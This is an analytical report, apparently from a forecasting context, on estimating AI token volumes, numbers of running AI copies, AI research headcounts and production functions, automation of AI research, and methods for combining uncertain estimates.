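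OpenAI has published less. At its developer event in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API platform, or 8.6 trillion a day, close to the 7 billion a minute that Google reported for its API at about that time. The figure presumably excludes ChatGPT, which had over 800 million weekly users. Outsiders have to estimate OpenAI's total from its revenue, chips or electricity use.

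### Dividing revenue by price

The revenue route uses the formula

tokens = revenue / average price per token

The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* reports that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, its income from subscriptions and contracts scaled up to a year, was over $20 billion by the end of 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites a price index that fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September. At those prices, $20 billion a year would buy 27 trillion tokens a day at $2 per million, or 55 trillion at 99 cents.

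Neither price is from 2025, and the right price for OpenAI could be higher. Pichai said that a company processing a trillion tokens a day would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of its work from other frontier models to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. That implies a saving of at least $3.40 per million tokens moved, so the other models must cost more than that. At $3.40, the estimate for OpenAI falls to 16 trillion tokens a day.

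The index's average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models or send more cached text, which developers usually sell at a discount. Its fall in three months therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers halved their prices.

Estimating volume from revenue works best for API customers, who pay by the token. Most ChatGPT subscribers pay a fixed fee however much they use it. At $2 per million tokens, the 6 billion tokens a minute on OpenAI's API would bring in $6.3 billion a year. That is a plausible share of OpenAI's $20 billion in annual revenue, but outsiders can't check it because, as The Decoder notes, the API's share is unclear.

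Estimates based on revenue leave out free use, so they understate the total volume. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that OpenAI spent 40 to 50% of its inference compute in 2025 on users who paid nothing. If a FLOP yielded as many tokens for free users as for paying ones, the total would be 1.7 to 2 times the paid volume, which would raise the estimate of 27 trillion tokens a day to between 46 and 55 trillion. If free users mostly got smaller models, their share of the tokens was larger than their share of the compute. Revenue would be almost useless for estimating Google's volume, because nobody pays by the token for a summary in a search page.

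### Dividing compute by FLOP per token

An estimator can also start from the chips that serve users:

tokens per second = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation / (2 × active parameters)

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute for inference. Assume that this came to 850,000 H100e, that utilisation was 10% and that the average model had 100 billion active parameters. The result is

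850,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.10 / (2 × 100 × 10⁹) = 420 million tokens per second

or 36 trillion a day. The number of chips is the best-supported of these inputs. The next table keeps it fixed and varies the other two, giving trillions of tokens a day.

| Utilisation | 30 billion active parameters | 100 billion | 500 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 24 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 121 | 36 | 7.3 |
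| 30% | 363 | 109 | 22 |

The highest result is 250 times the lowest. A wide range is hard to avoid because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its main models or their utilisation. Utilisation also depends on what users do, because chips are used much more efficiently when a model reads a long document than when it writes a long answer. Demand also varies over the day, so some chips sit idle at night.

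Other details change the estimate less. Serving a model with 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed. OpenAI also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them all together. This lets the main model generate text faster when proposals are accepted, but the rejected ones use compute without appearing in the text.

If OpenAI's API alone handled 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, the three lowest results in the table are too low, unless cached tokens made up much of the traffic. Estimating from revenue gives 16 to 55 trillion tokens a day for paid use, and up to twice that with free users included. Since the two methods use almost entirely different evidence, a total of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 seems a reasonable estimate.

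Dean (2025) made a similar calculation for 2024 in *Compute Forecast*. His forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. He assumed that OpenAI used an average of 75,000 H100s to serve customers at 10% utilisation, which gave him an estimate of about 2 trillion tokens a day. His inputs imply a model with almost 150 billion active parameters.

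To check this, Dean started with Altman's February 2024 statement that OpenAI generated 100 billion words a day, or about 130 billion tokens. He assumed that the volume tripled by the middle of the year and then quadrupled, which gave an average of roughly a trillion, and he doubled this to include input. The result matched his figure of 2 trillion, but it is 15 times the volume that Altman reported, and the whole increase comes from Dean's assumptions. The match therefore shows little more than that 2 trillion was possible.

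### Dividing energy by energy per request

Electricity gives an estimate of requests instead of tokens:

requests = energy used for serving / energy per request

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. That figure included the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, machines kept idle in reserve, and the data centre's cooling and power losses. It excluded training, the user's device and the internet connection between that device and the data centre. Counting only the active AI chips, Google's estimate was 0.10 watt-hours. Two months earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had written that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what that covered.

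If half of OpenAI's 1.9 GW had served users around the clock at the end of 2025, it would have used 22.8 million kilowatt-hours a day, enough for 67 billion requests at 0.34 watt-hours each. ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users at about that time, so each of them would have had to send about 75 requests a day, which is clearly too many.

The energy figures describe ordinary chat, but much of the electricity must have gone to other uses. Agents, long documents, video and long chains of reasoning all take far more energy per request, and chips rarely draw their full power all day. Google's figure is also a median. Estimating the number of requests from total energy requires the average, which a few very heavy requests can raise well above the median. With today's published figures, dividing total energy by energy per request gives at best an upper limit on the number of requests.

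### Estimating the number of AI copies

Dividing tokens per second by the speed of one copy gives the number of AI copies. This number is difficult to estimate because the operator can choose the speed. Dean worked through this choice in detail for the research assistants in *AI 2027*.

Dean first projected that the world's AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, and that the leading developer would use 15 to 20% of it. He assumed that this developer would use 6% of its compute to run AI researchers. That gives 400,000 H100e for early 2027, which he converted into 4,000 specialised inference chips that he expected the company to design itself. He assumed that each chip would have the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory speed of 200.

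Memory speed matters most here because, to write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and each copy's working memory of the text so far. Dean assumed a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 of the chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory. After a reserve for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain. If each copy works with 20,000 tokens of text on average, 440 copies fit on the chip. To write one token for each of the 440 copies, the chip reads a total of 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

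A thousand such chips could therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If the company instead spread the model over groups of ten chips and ran only ten copies on each group, the same thousand chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall by a factor of 15.

Dean chose a point between these extremes. He forecast 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in the first quarter of 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the fourth quarter, by which time better algorithms would have shrunk the model to 2 trillion parameters. His summary instead gives about a million copies at 500 words (around 670 tokens) a second by the end of the year. That is 2.6 times the total fourth-quarter output in his table, so it is important to check which version is being quoted.

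Some of Dean's assumptions have held up well. He expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million by then. He assumed the leading company would have about 9% of the total around then, and OpenAI's share was also about 9%, based on Epoch AI's figures.

The size of the model looks less certain. Dean based it on training runs that would reach 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2026, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. If models in 2027 are smaller than Dean assumed, the same chips could run more copies or faster ones.

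*OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer event in September, describes a tier of GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, that writes 300 tokens a second. It is up to eight times as fast as the standard tier and costs six times as much per token. If the price reflects the chip time used, a given fleet writes a sixth as many tokens on the fast tier. At the full eightfold speed, it can therefore run only a forty-eighth as many copies. But OpenAI may charge more simply because some customers will pay for speed. Either way, an estimate of the number of copies means little unless it also gives their speed.

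AI use inside the laboratories has grown quickly since Dean wrote. To check his figures for 2024, he calculated that each OpenAI employee used about 800,000 tokens a day. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers now spend around $600 each a day on tokens, and some spend over $7,000. At 99 cents per million tokens, $600 buys about 600 million. At $10 per million, it would buy 60 million, still 75 times Dean's figure.

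Google's internal developer tools processed over 3 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, up from half a trillion in March. Dean's 300,000 copies, at 230 tokens a second each, would write 6 trillion a day. Google's count reached about half that almost a year early, but it probably includes a lot of text that agents re-read, while Dean counted only newly written tokens. Google's engineers also did much of this work with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model that is probably far smaller than the one Dean had in mind.

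Anthropic estimates that roughly 30,000 agents are running inside the company at any one time, a tenth of Dean's figure for early 2027. The 2026 agents may produce less than a tenth of the output, because an agent can spend minutes waiting for a program to finish, whereas each of Dean's copies writes continuously.

### Use that outsiders can't see

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it without reporting that use. In July 2026 Pichai said that people had downloaded Google's open Gemma models over 900 million times, including more than 300 million downloads of Gemma 4 since April. Downloads are poor evidence of use, because one person may download a model and never run it, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers.

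If one in ten Gemma 4 downloads led to a copy that handled 100,000 tokens a day, these copies would together handle 3 trillion tokens a day, about 3% of the daily total for Google's own products in May. If every download led to a copy that handled a million tokens a day, the total would be 300 trillion, almost three times as much as Google's products. Chip sales don't resolve this uncertainty, because Gemma models are small enough to run on phones and laptops, and estimates of the world's AI chips leave those devices out.

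Company figures also miss some use of closed models when another company's cloud serves them. OpenAI's figure of 6 billion tokens a minute covers its own API platform, so it presumably excludes use of its models on Microsoft's cloud. Google's API figures cover only Google's own models, so they exclude Claude's traffic on Google's cloud.

Cloud companies sometimes give partial figures. Tunguz cites Microsoft's report that it expected over 250 customers to process more than a trillion tokens each in a year. Together, those customers would process at least 0.7 trillion tokens a day, but the true total could be many times higher because the largest customers may be far above the threshold and smaller customers aren't counted.

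Inference that no person requests is the hardest kind to observe. Developers run models to write training data and to check other models' output. Dean guessed that in 2024 OpenAI's models processed about 500 trillion tokens to generate synthetic data, compared with 800 trillion for customers. He also assumed that a cheaper model would monitor about half of all the text going in and out. He calls his estimates of how developers use their compute exploratory, and they may be far off. But if they are roughly right, a count of customers' tokens would have missed close to half of what OpenAI's models processed that year.

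## How many people do AI research, and what does the number tell a forecaster?

Better algorithms depend on researchers' ideas and on the compute used to test them, so many forecasting models take both research staff and experiment compute as inputs. Research staff are harder to count than they seem, because most available figures cover whole companies, including lawyers and sales staff. A headcount also leaves out the part of the research that AI systems now do.

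### Where staff numbers come from

The most reliable figures are in Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), the company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026. That is a 5.6-fold increase in 21 months, or 2.7-fold a year. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* places the later figure on page 228 of the filing. Headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, so Anthropic must have had about 1,960 employees a year earlier.

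For other developers, outsiders depend on company statements, press reports and market research firms. For example, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, news organisations reported that over 700 of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave with him. Market research firms such as RocketReach and LeadIQ sell regular headcount estimates for thousands of companies. They don't always explain their methods, which can include collecting LinkedIn profiles, surveying companies and reading the news.

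*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) collects such figures for the leading developers and fits a growth rate to each. It also compares its counts with Epoch AI's, which draw on press reports but not on market research firms. The table gives both sets of counts for September 2025 and the count implied by Anthropic's filing.

| Developer | Employees, September 2025 | Growth per year | Main evidence |
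| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1,960 | 2.7-fold | Filing |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4-fold | Market research firms |
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 2.0-fold | Market research firms |
| OpenAI | About 3,700 | 1.7-fold | Press reports |
| Google DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4-fold | Press reports and an earlier study |

Heninger found too little data to fit a trend for Meta's AI division, xAI or DeepSeek, but the latest estimate for each was lower than for any of the three developers in the table.

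We can check the outside counts against Anthropic's filing. Heninger's figure for September 2025 was about 17% too high, but his growth rate was too low, so the errors nearly cancel. Extending his trend by a year gives about 5,500 employees, within 5% of the number Anthropic reported. The true growth rate was between his estimate and the threefold growth that the press reports pointed to.

For OpenAI the disagreement is much larger. Press counts and market research agreed until the end of 2023, but since then the press counts have been about half as high. If the press counts kept growing at their own rate, they wouldn't reach 7,400 until 2027. Heninger doesn't know why the counts differ, though he notes that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers. Market research also overshot for Anthropic, so the press figure is probably more accurate. Online profiles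 could easily include contractors and people who have already left.

Growth rates fitted to such data are imprecise too. Some sources give only the year of a count, and Heninger dated those counts 1 July. He found that choosing a different date could change a growth rate by as much as 0.4, which would turn 2-fold annual growth into 1.6-fold or 2.4-fold.

### From employees to research labour

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report how many AI researchers they employ, by team and seniority. The count leaves out business, operations, marketing and legal staff. It also leaves out people who build products on top of existing models, many of whom are engineers and would look like researchers on LinkedIn.

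If between 30% and 60% of Anthropic's employees do research, the company has between 1,600 and 3,200 researchers. A forecaster who needs only the growth rate can ignore the share of employees who do research, as long as it stays constant. At Anthropic it may have fallen, because revenue rose about 13-fold in a year and the company presumably needed many more people to deal with customers. If the share fell from 50% to 40% over that year, research staff grew 2.2-fold while total staff grew 2.7-fold.

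When a company grows this fast, its latest headcount is also well above its average for the year. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, but if it grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 3,400 over the preceding year. Comparing the September headcount with a full year of compute would overstate the labour by more than half.

Growth at one company is also weak evidence of growth across the whole field. When Anthropic hires a researcher from Google DeepMind, its headcount rises without adding to the world's supply of AI researchers. A model of worldwide progress needs the total, so using Anthropic's 2.7-fold growth instead would be a mistake. For comparison, Davidson's model starts with research labour for software growing by about 20% a year.

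Anthropic's figures suggest that payroll costs can't reliably stand in for missing headcounts, although companies disclose them more often. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports personnel expenses of $3.15 billion for the first half of 2026, 5.9 times as much as a year before, although headcount grew less than half as fast. Most of the increase came from shares and options. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that personnel costs then fell from $1.86 billion in the second quarter to $1.71 billion in the third, when Anthropic was presumably still hiring. About $1.1 billion of the third-quarter figure was stock-based pay.

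### Labour and compute in a research production function

Forecasting models estimate progress from staff numbers using a research production function, a formula for how much research a developer gets done with given amounts of labour and compute. In the examples below, research labour *L*, experiment compute *C* and research output *R* are all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1.

The simplest common version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

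*R* = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly output depends on labour. If *a* is 0.5 and staff double while compute stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

A Cobb-Douglas function fixes in advance how easily one input can replace the other. The constant-elasticity form leaves this open:

*R* = (*a* × *L*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

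Here *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity measures how strongly a developer would shift from one input to the other when their relative price changes. Labour and compute are good substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and poor substitutes, or complements, when it is below 1. When *σ* equals 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

Take the same doubling of staff with *a* = 0.5. If the two are good substitutes, with *σ* = 2, then *ρ* is 0.5 and

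*R* = (0.5 × 2^0.5 + 0.5)² = 1.46

If they are poor substitutes, with *σ* = 0.5, then *ρ* is −1 and

*R* = 1 / (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5) = 1.33

The gap between a 46% and a 33% gain is small, but it becomes much larger when labour grows a hundredfold, as it might if AI systems could do a researcher's job. The next table gives research output for several increases in labour, with compute unchanged.

| Research labour | *σ* = 2 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.2 |
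| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.19 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.19 |

As research staff grows, output soon reaches a ceiling if researchers are poor substitutes for compute, because they are all waiting for the same chips, but there is no ceiling if they are good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, therefore matters little for forecasting what the next few thousand hires will achieve, but a great deal for forecasting what automated researchers will achieve. Ordinary growth in staff gives little information about its value.

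The effect of adding staff also depends on *a*. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a developer that allocates its research budget efficiently spends a share *a* of it on labour. If compute takes two thirds of the budget, *a* is one third and doubling the staff raises output by only 26%.

With that value, the dispute over OpenAI's headcount matters little. Its compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If its research staff doubled each year, research output would grow by a factor of 2^(1/3) × 4^(2/3) = 3.2 a year, and with 1.7-fold growth in staff it would grow by a factor of 3.0. The twofold disagreement about how many people OpenAI employs doesn't affect these figures, because the formula uses staff relative to today's level.

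### Are researchers and compute substitutes?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chips became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how far each developer shifted towards compute in response. Their basic version put *σ* well above 1, which makes the two good substitutes, but their other version put it close to zero.

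The basic version measures compute as all the computation available for experiments. The other version assumes that only experiments near the size of the largest current models are informative, so it measures compute as the number of such experiments a developer could run.

An invented example shows why this changes the result so much. Suppose computation becomes 4 times cheaper relative to a researcher's pay, and developers respond by using 16 times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity is then ln 16 / ln 4 = 2. Now suppose the largest models also take 16 times as much compute to train as before. Each near-frontier experiment then costs 16 / 4 = 4 times as much relative to pay, but each researcher can still run the same number of them, so the elasticity is zero.

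Both answers therefore come from the same history, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle which one to use. The choice depends on whether small experiments are good guides to large models. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Someone who had tested it only at the smaller scale would have badly underestimated its value, which favours the near-frontier version. But they would still have picked the right design, so small experiments are of some use. The truth is probably between the two versions, which is consistent with almost any of the values of *σ* in the table above.

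If an outside source overstates a developer's headcount by a factor of two in the later years, as market research firms may have done for OpenAI, it understates compute per researcher by the same factor. In the invented example, correcting this would raise the first elasticity from 2 to 2.5 and change the second to −0.5, which makes no economic sense. The headcount datasets also overlap. Half of Heninger's data points for DeepMind come from Whitfill and Wu, so his count is a poor check on theirs.

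Other researchers have debated this question without settling it. A literature review by Chan and colleagues cites Eth and Davidson (2025), who explore how software progress alone could keep accelerating, and Erdil and Barnett (2025), who argue that automating AI research alone likely won't speed up AI progress. The review also cites Ho and Whitfill (2025), who criticize both the data and the models used in this debate. A developer could produce better evidence by giving comparable teams different compute budgets and measuring how much each gets done.

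Until someone does, it makes sense to run a forecast twice, once with *σ* above 1 and once with *σ* below 1. Averaging the two results would hide how much they disagree, since a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by 30 in the first case and by 2 in the second.

### What headcount misses when AI does the work

In all these formulas, *L* stands for research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. Headcount was a reasonable measure of labour while people did nearly all the work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that the model carries the work forward under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

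A forecaster could try to convert this into extra labour. If Claude took over 26% of the work and people spent the time they saved on the rest, each researcher would get through 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much. Other figures from Anthropic suggest a much larger effect. The same formula would give a factor of 10 for Claude's 90% share of contributions to the company's code. Mint (2026) reports from the filing that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

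The smallest of these factors, 1.35, is the most plausible for research as a whole, since writing code is only one part of the job and more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful code. But even that figure is shaky, because it assumes that the work Claude leads would otherwise have taken people 26% of their time, and some of it may be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. If compute is the bottleneck, a large increase in labour also has only a modest effect. With *σ* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5, even ten times the labour would raise research output by a factor of only 1.8.

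Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work for the index, and it published the result about a month before it filed to sell shares. As Mint points out, the company wants investors to see it as highly productive. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might instead understate automation to avoid government intervention. Outsiders can't check the figure without access to the company's records.

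Headcount is a poor sign of automation. It could fall as AI takes over research work, and Chan and colleagues list such a fall as a possible signal. But they also expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because people who choose the direction of research can get more done with AI's help. Anthropic's staff grew 2.7-fold in the same year that Claude's role expanded quickly, so a forecaster would have been wrong to treat that growth as evidence against automation. Using headcount alone as *L* would also have left out whatever Claude added.

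The effect of automation can also be very uneven over time. If AI does 90% of the work without using any human time, the formula above gives a tenfold gain. Going from 90% to 99% gives another tenfold gain, although the index would rise by only nine points. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that automating the last task that holds up the rest could speed up progress dramatically but barely change any measure of this kind.

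### The capital share of research spending

Chan and colleagues propose another measure, which uses accounts in place of judgements about who led the work:

capital share = compute costs for research and development / total research and development spending × 100

As AI systems replace human work, more of the money should go to compute and less to salaries. Companies already record both, so the split would be easy to measure.

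Outsiders can make a rough estimate for Anthropic. OnlyCFO (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1*, calculates that the company's gross margin for the first half of 2026 would be about 55.5% if half of its research and development spending counted as a cost of revenue. Revenue was $16.29 billion and the actual cost of revenue was $2.38 billion, so total research and development spending must have been

2 × (16.29 × (1 − 0.555) − 2.38) = $9.7 billion

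Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, which then gives a capital share of about 61%. If free access to Claude cost almost nothing, the share could be as high as 67%. Some of the internal use may have had nothing to do with research, which would lower the share.

The trend in compute's share of spending is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic's research and development spending rose about fivefold from the first half of 2025, and estimated that the compute part rose 4.9-fold, so compute's share hardly changed. Across the whole company, compute fell from 81% to 74% of combined spending on compute and personnel. However, EconoTimes reports that stock-based pay alone rose by $1.9 billion, and without that increase compute's share would have risen to 88%. The fall therefore may not mean that Anthropic had become more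 dependent on human labour.

Anthropic's stock market listing could distort the measure further. International Business Times UK reports that if the company had completed its share sale on 30 June, it would have recorded $2.9 billion of accumulated employee share awards at once. If all those awards had gone to research staff, the capital share for the half-year would have dropped from 61% to 47% with no change in how anyone worked. It would be sensible to calculate the measure with and without stock-based pay.

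Compute's share of spending could also rise for reasons other than automation. Chan and colleagues mention larger training runs, changes in the price of compute and waste. Anthropic's costly short-term contracts in the third quarter, for example, would have raised the share. The effect of cheaper chips depends on *σ*, the same elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate. If *σ* is above 1, developers buy so much extra compute that its share of spending rises, and if *σ* is below 1, the share falls. To distinguish automation from these other causes, a forecaster would also need to know how much of the compute went to running AI systems as researchers and how much to training new ones.

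## How are uncertain estimates combined, and how well have they held up?

Estimates of compute, AI use and research labour usually come from multiplying or dividing several uncertain numbers. For example, a hardware-based estimate of training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. The uncertainty of the result depends on how wide each input's range is and whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

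### Errors in a product

If an estimate of 100 is right within a factor of 3, the true value lies between 33 and 300. The upper error of 200 is three times the lower error of 67, but the two are equal on a logarithmic scale, because multiplying by 3 adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the logarithm and dividing by 3 subtracts it. Logarithms also turn a product into a sum, so estimators can combine independent errors with the standard rule for sums, which is to square the errors, add the squares and take the square root.

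Suppose that the 90% intervals for three factors are 2, 3 and 1.5 times either way. If the errors are independent, the error of the product is

√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)²) = √(0.48 + 1.21 + 0.16) = 1.36

and e^1.36 = 3.9, so the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.9. It is unlikely that all three factors are far off in the same direction at once. If the errors always move together, however, they never cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9.

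The factor with the widest range, here the second, contributes the most uncertainty to the product. Learning it exactly would reduce the product's uncertainty from 3.9 times to 2.2 times, while learning the third factor exactly would reduce it only to 3.7 times.

*Hugging Carbon* applies the same rule to percentage errors. This works well for small errors, such as 10% and 20%, which combine to 22%. But the three factors above can be too low by 100%, 200% and 50%. Those errors would combine to 229%, and subtracting 229% from an estimate gives a negative amount of compute.

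Correlated errors can also be harmless. If OpenAI's figures for its own electric capacity and for Anthropic's both cover whole buildings instead of just the computing equipment, both companies have fewer chips than outsiders think, but the ratio of their chip counts hardly changes.

### Simulating many errors at once

This rule covers products, but a developer's spending on final training runs is a sum of products, one for each model. Logarithms don't simplify sums, so estimators usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 90% interval.

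Denain and Wu used 50,000 draws in their study of spending on final training runs. Each draw included values for utilisation, price per chip-hour and, for models whose training compute was unclear, the number of FLOP. Their utilisation range of 15 to 35% runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so a fifth of the draws fall outside it. The matching 90% interval is about 13 to 39%. Using the published range as a 90% interval in another calculation would make the result look too certain.

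In each draw, Denain and Wu used the same utilisation and price for all models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period, not on the particular model. This makes the total much more uncertain than independent draws would. Suppose a developer trained ten models with the same, exactly known amount of compute. With Denain and Wu's ranges, the cost of each model is uncertain by a factor of 2.0. If every model had its own independent utilisation and price, high and low values would largely cancel, and the total would be uncertain by a factor of only about 1.3. With shared values, nothing cancels, so the total is also uncertain by a factor of 2.0.

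The published results show the same effect. For MiniMax without its video models, the 90% interval for the share of final runs extends a factor of 1.9 in either direction. Uncertainty in a shared utilisation and price would alone produce almost exactly that width.

A common price is easy to defend, since MiniMax rents all its research compute in the same cloud market. A common utilisation is more doubtful, because *Hugging Carbon* cites measurements in which the same type of chip achieved 160 trillion FLOP/s on an ordinary model but 115 trillion on a mixture-of-experts model. The best simulation would probably draw one common utilisation and then adjust it a little for each model. Denain and Wu's use of the same utilisation for every model makes the intervals somewhat too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow.

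A simulation captures uncertainty only in the inputs it varies. Kumar and Manning ran their forecast of model counts 1,000 times, varying the growth of compute, the share of the largest model and the way compute is divided among smaller ones. They fixed the share of compute used for training at 40% and later 30%, although they note that public estimates of this share vary widely. They cite one model in which it is 90% for 2024. They tested other shares separately, but the 90% intervals in their main results don't reflect uncertainty about the training share.

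### Merging two estimates of the same quantity

When two methods give different answers, an estimator can average the logarithms and give the more precise estimate more weight. Each weight is 1 divided by the square of the logarithmic error. Suppose that one estimate is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 3 times and another is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 10 times. Their weights are

1 / (ln 3)² = 0.83 and 1 / (ln 10)² = 0.19

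so the first estimate gets 81% of the total weight. The merged estimate is

(2 × 10²⁶)^0.81 × (5 × 10²⁶)^0.19 = 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

with a logarithmic error of 1 / √(0.83 + 0.19) = 0.99, or a factor of 2.7. The second estimate is very rough, so it improves the precision only from 3 to 2.7 times.

The same method applies to GPT-4.5. The hardware range of 1.1 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to an estimate of 2.3 × 10²⁶ within a factor of about 2.1. The estimate from test scores was 6.4 × 10²⁵ within a factor of 10. Combining the two gives 2.1 × 10²⁶ within a factor of 2.0, so the test scores add almost nothing. The formula also can't correct for bias. If GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its size because OpenAI did little post-training, the right response is to discard the test-score estimate rather than average it in.

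Averaging can hide a serious disagreement between estimates. Kumar and Manning had two estimates of annual growth in total AI compute, 3.4-fold from Dean's forecast and 6.3-fold from the historical record. They gave the forecast three times as much weight as the historical record, a choice they acknowledge is subjective, and got 4.1-fold. They then added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so 90% of their draws fall between about 3.3 and 4.9. The simulation therefore almost never draws a growth rate as high as the historical one, even though that estimate received a quarter of the weight.

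Compute that grows 3.4-fold a year increases by a factor of 134 over four years, and compute that grows 6.3-fold a year increases by a factor of 1,575. Kumar and Manning also published results for other weights, but a simulation that used 3.4 in three quarters of its runs and 6.3 in the rest would have shown the disagreement in the main forecast.

### When two estimates share a source

The merging formula assumes that errors are independent, but the two calculations of GPT-4's training compute both used figures from the same leak. If each is accurate to within a factor of 3, the formula gives a merged estimate accurate to within a factor of 2.2. However, an error in the leak would affect both calculations, so the merged estimate is still only accurate to within a factor of 3.

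For several equally precise estimates, the error of their average is

error of one estimate × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of estimates and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The table shows the result when each estimate is right within 3 times.

| Number of estimates | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
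| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, no number of them can reduce the uncertainty below a factor of 2.2. Ten news articles that repeat one leak provide no more evidence than the leak itself.

Two estimates can share an assumption, which is harder to notice than a shared leak. Epoch AI chose its interpretation of OpenAI's gigawatt figure partly because it agreed better with the estimate from spending. The choice is reasonable, but it accounts for part of the agreement between the two estimates, so a forecaster shouldn't combine them as if they were independent.

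The same problem affects totals. *Hugging Carbon* assumes that every data centre uses 1.2 times as much power as the computing equipment inside it. If the true average is 1.4, the estimates that rely on this assumption are 14% too low, and adding up the estimates for thousands of models doesn't reduce that percentage.

### Anthropic's filing as a test

Anthropic's prospectus offers the best chance so far to compare outside figures with a company's own accounts. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion, which implies about $6.5 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives the prospectus figure as $7.33 billion, or 46% of OpenAI's.

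The earlier figure was therefore about 11% too low, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Anthropic's covers "compute and infrastructure", which may include more than cloud rent. OpenAI's $16 billion also comes only from a media report.

For 2024, one such accounting difference changes the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's by as much as the apparent error for 2025. Reuters reports that Anthropic's spending tripled in 2025, so it was about $2.4 billion in 2024. That is 42% of the $5.8 billion that OpenAI's investor figures gave for training, research and inference. The ratio falls to 36% if OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute that year, as Epoch AI assumed, instead of the $1 billion in the accounts.

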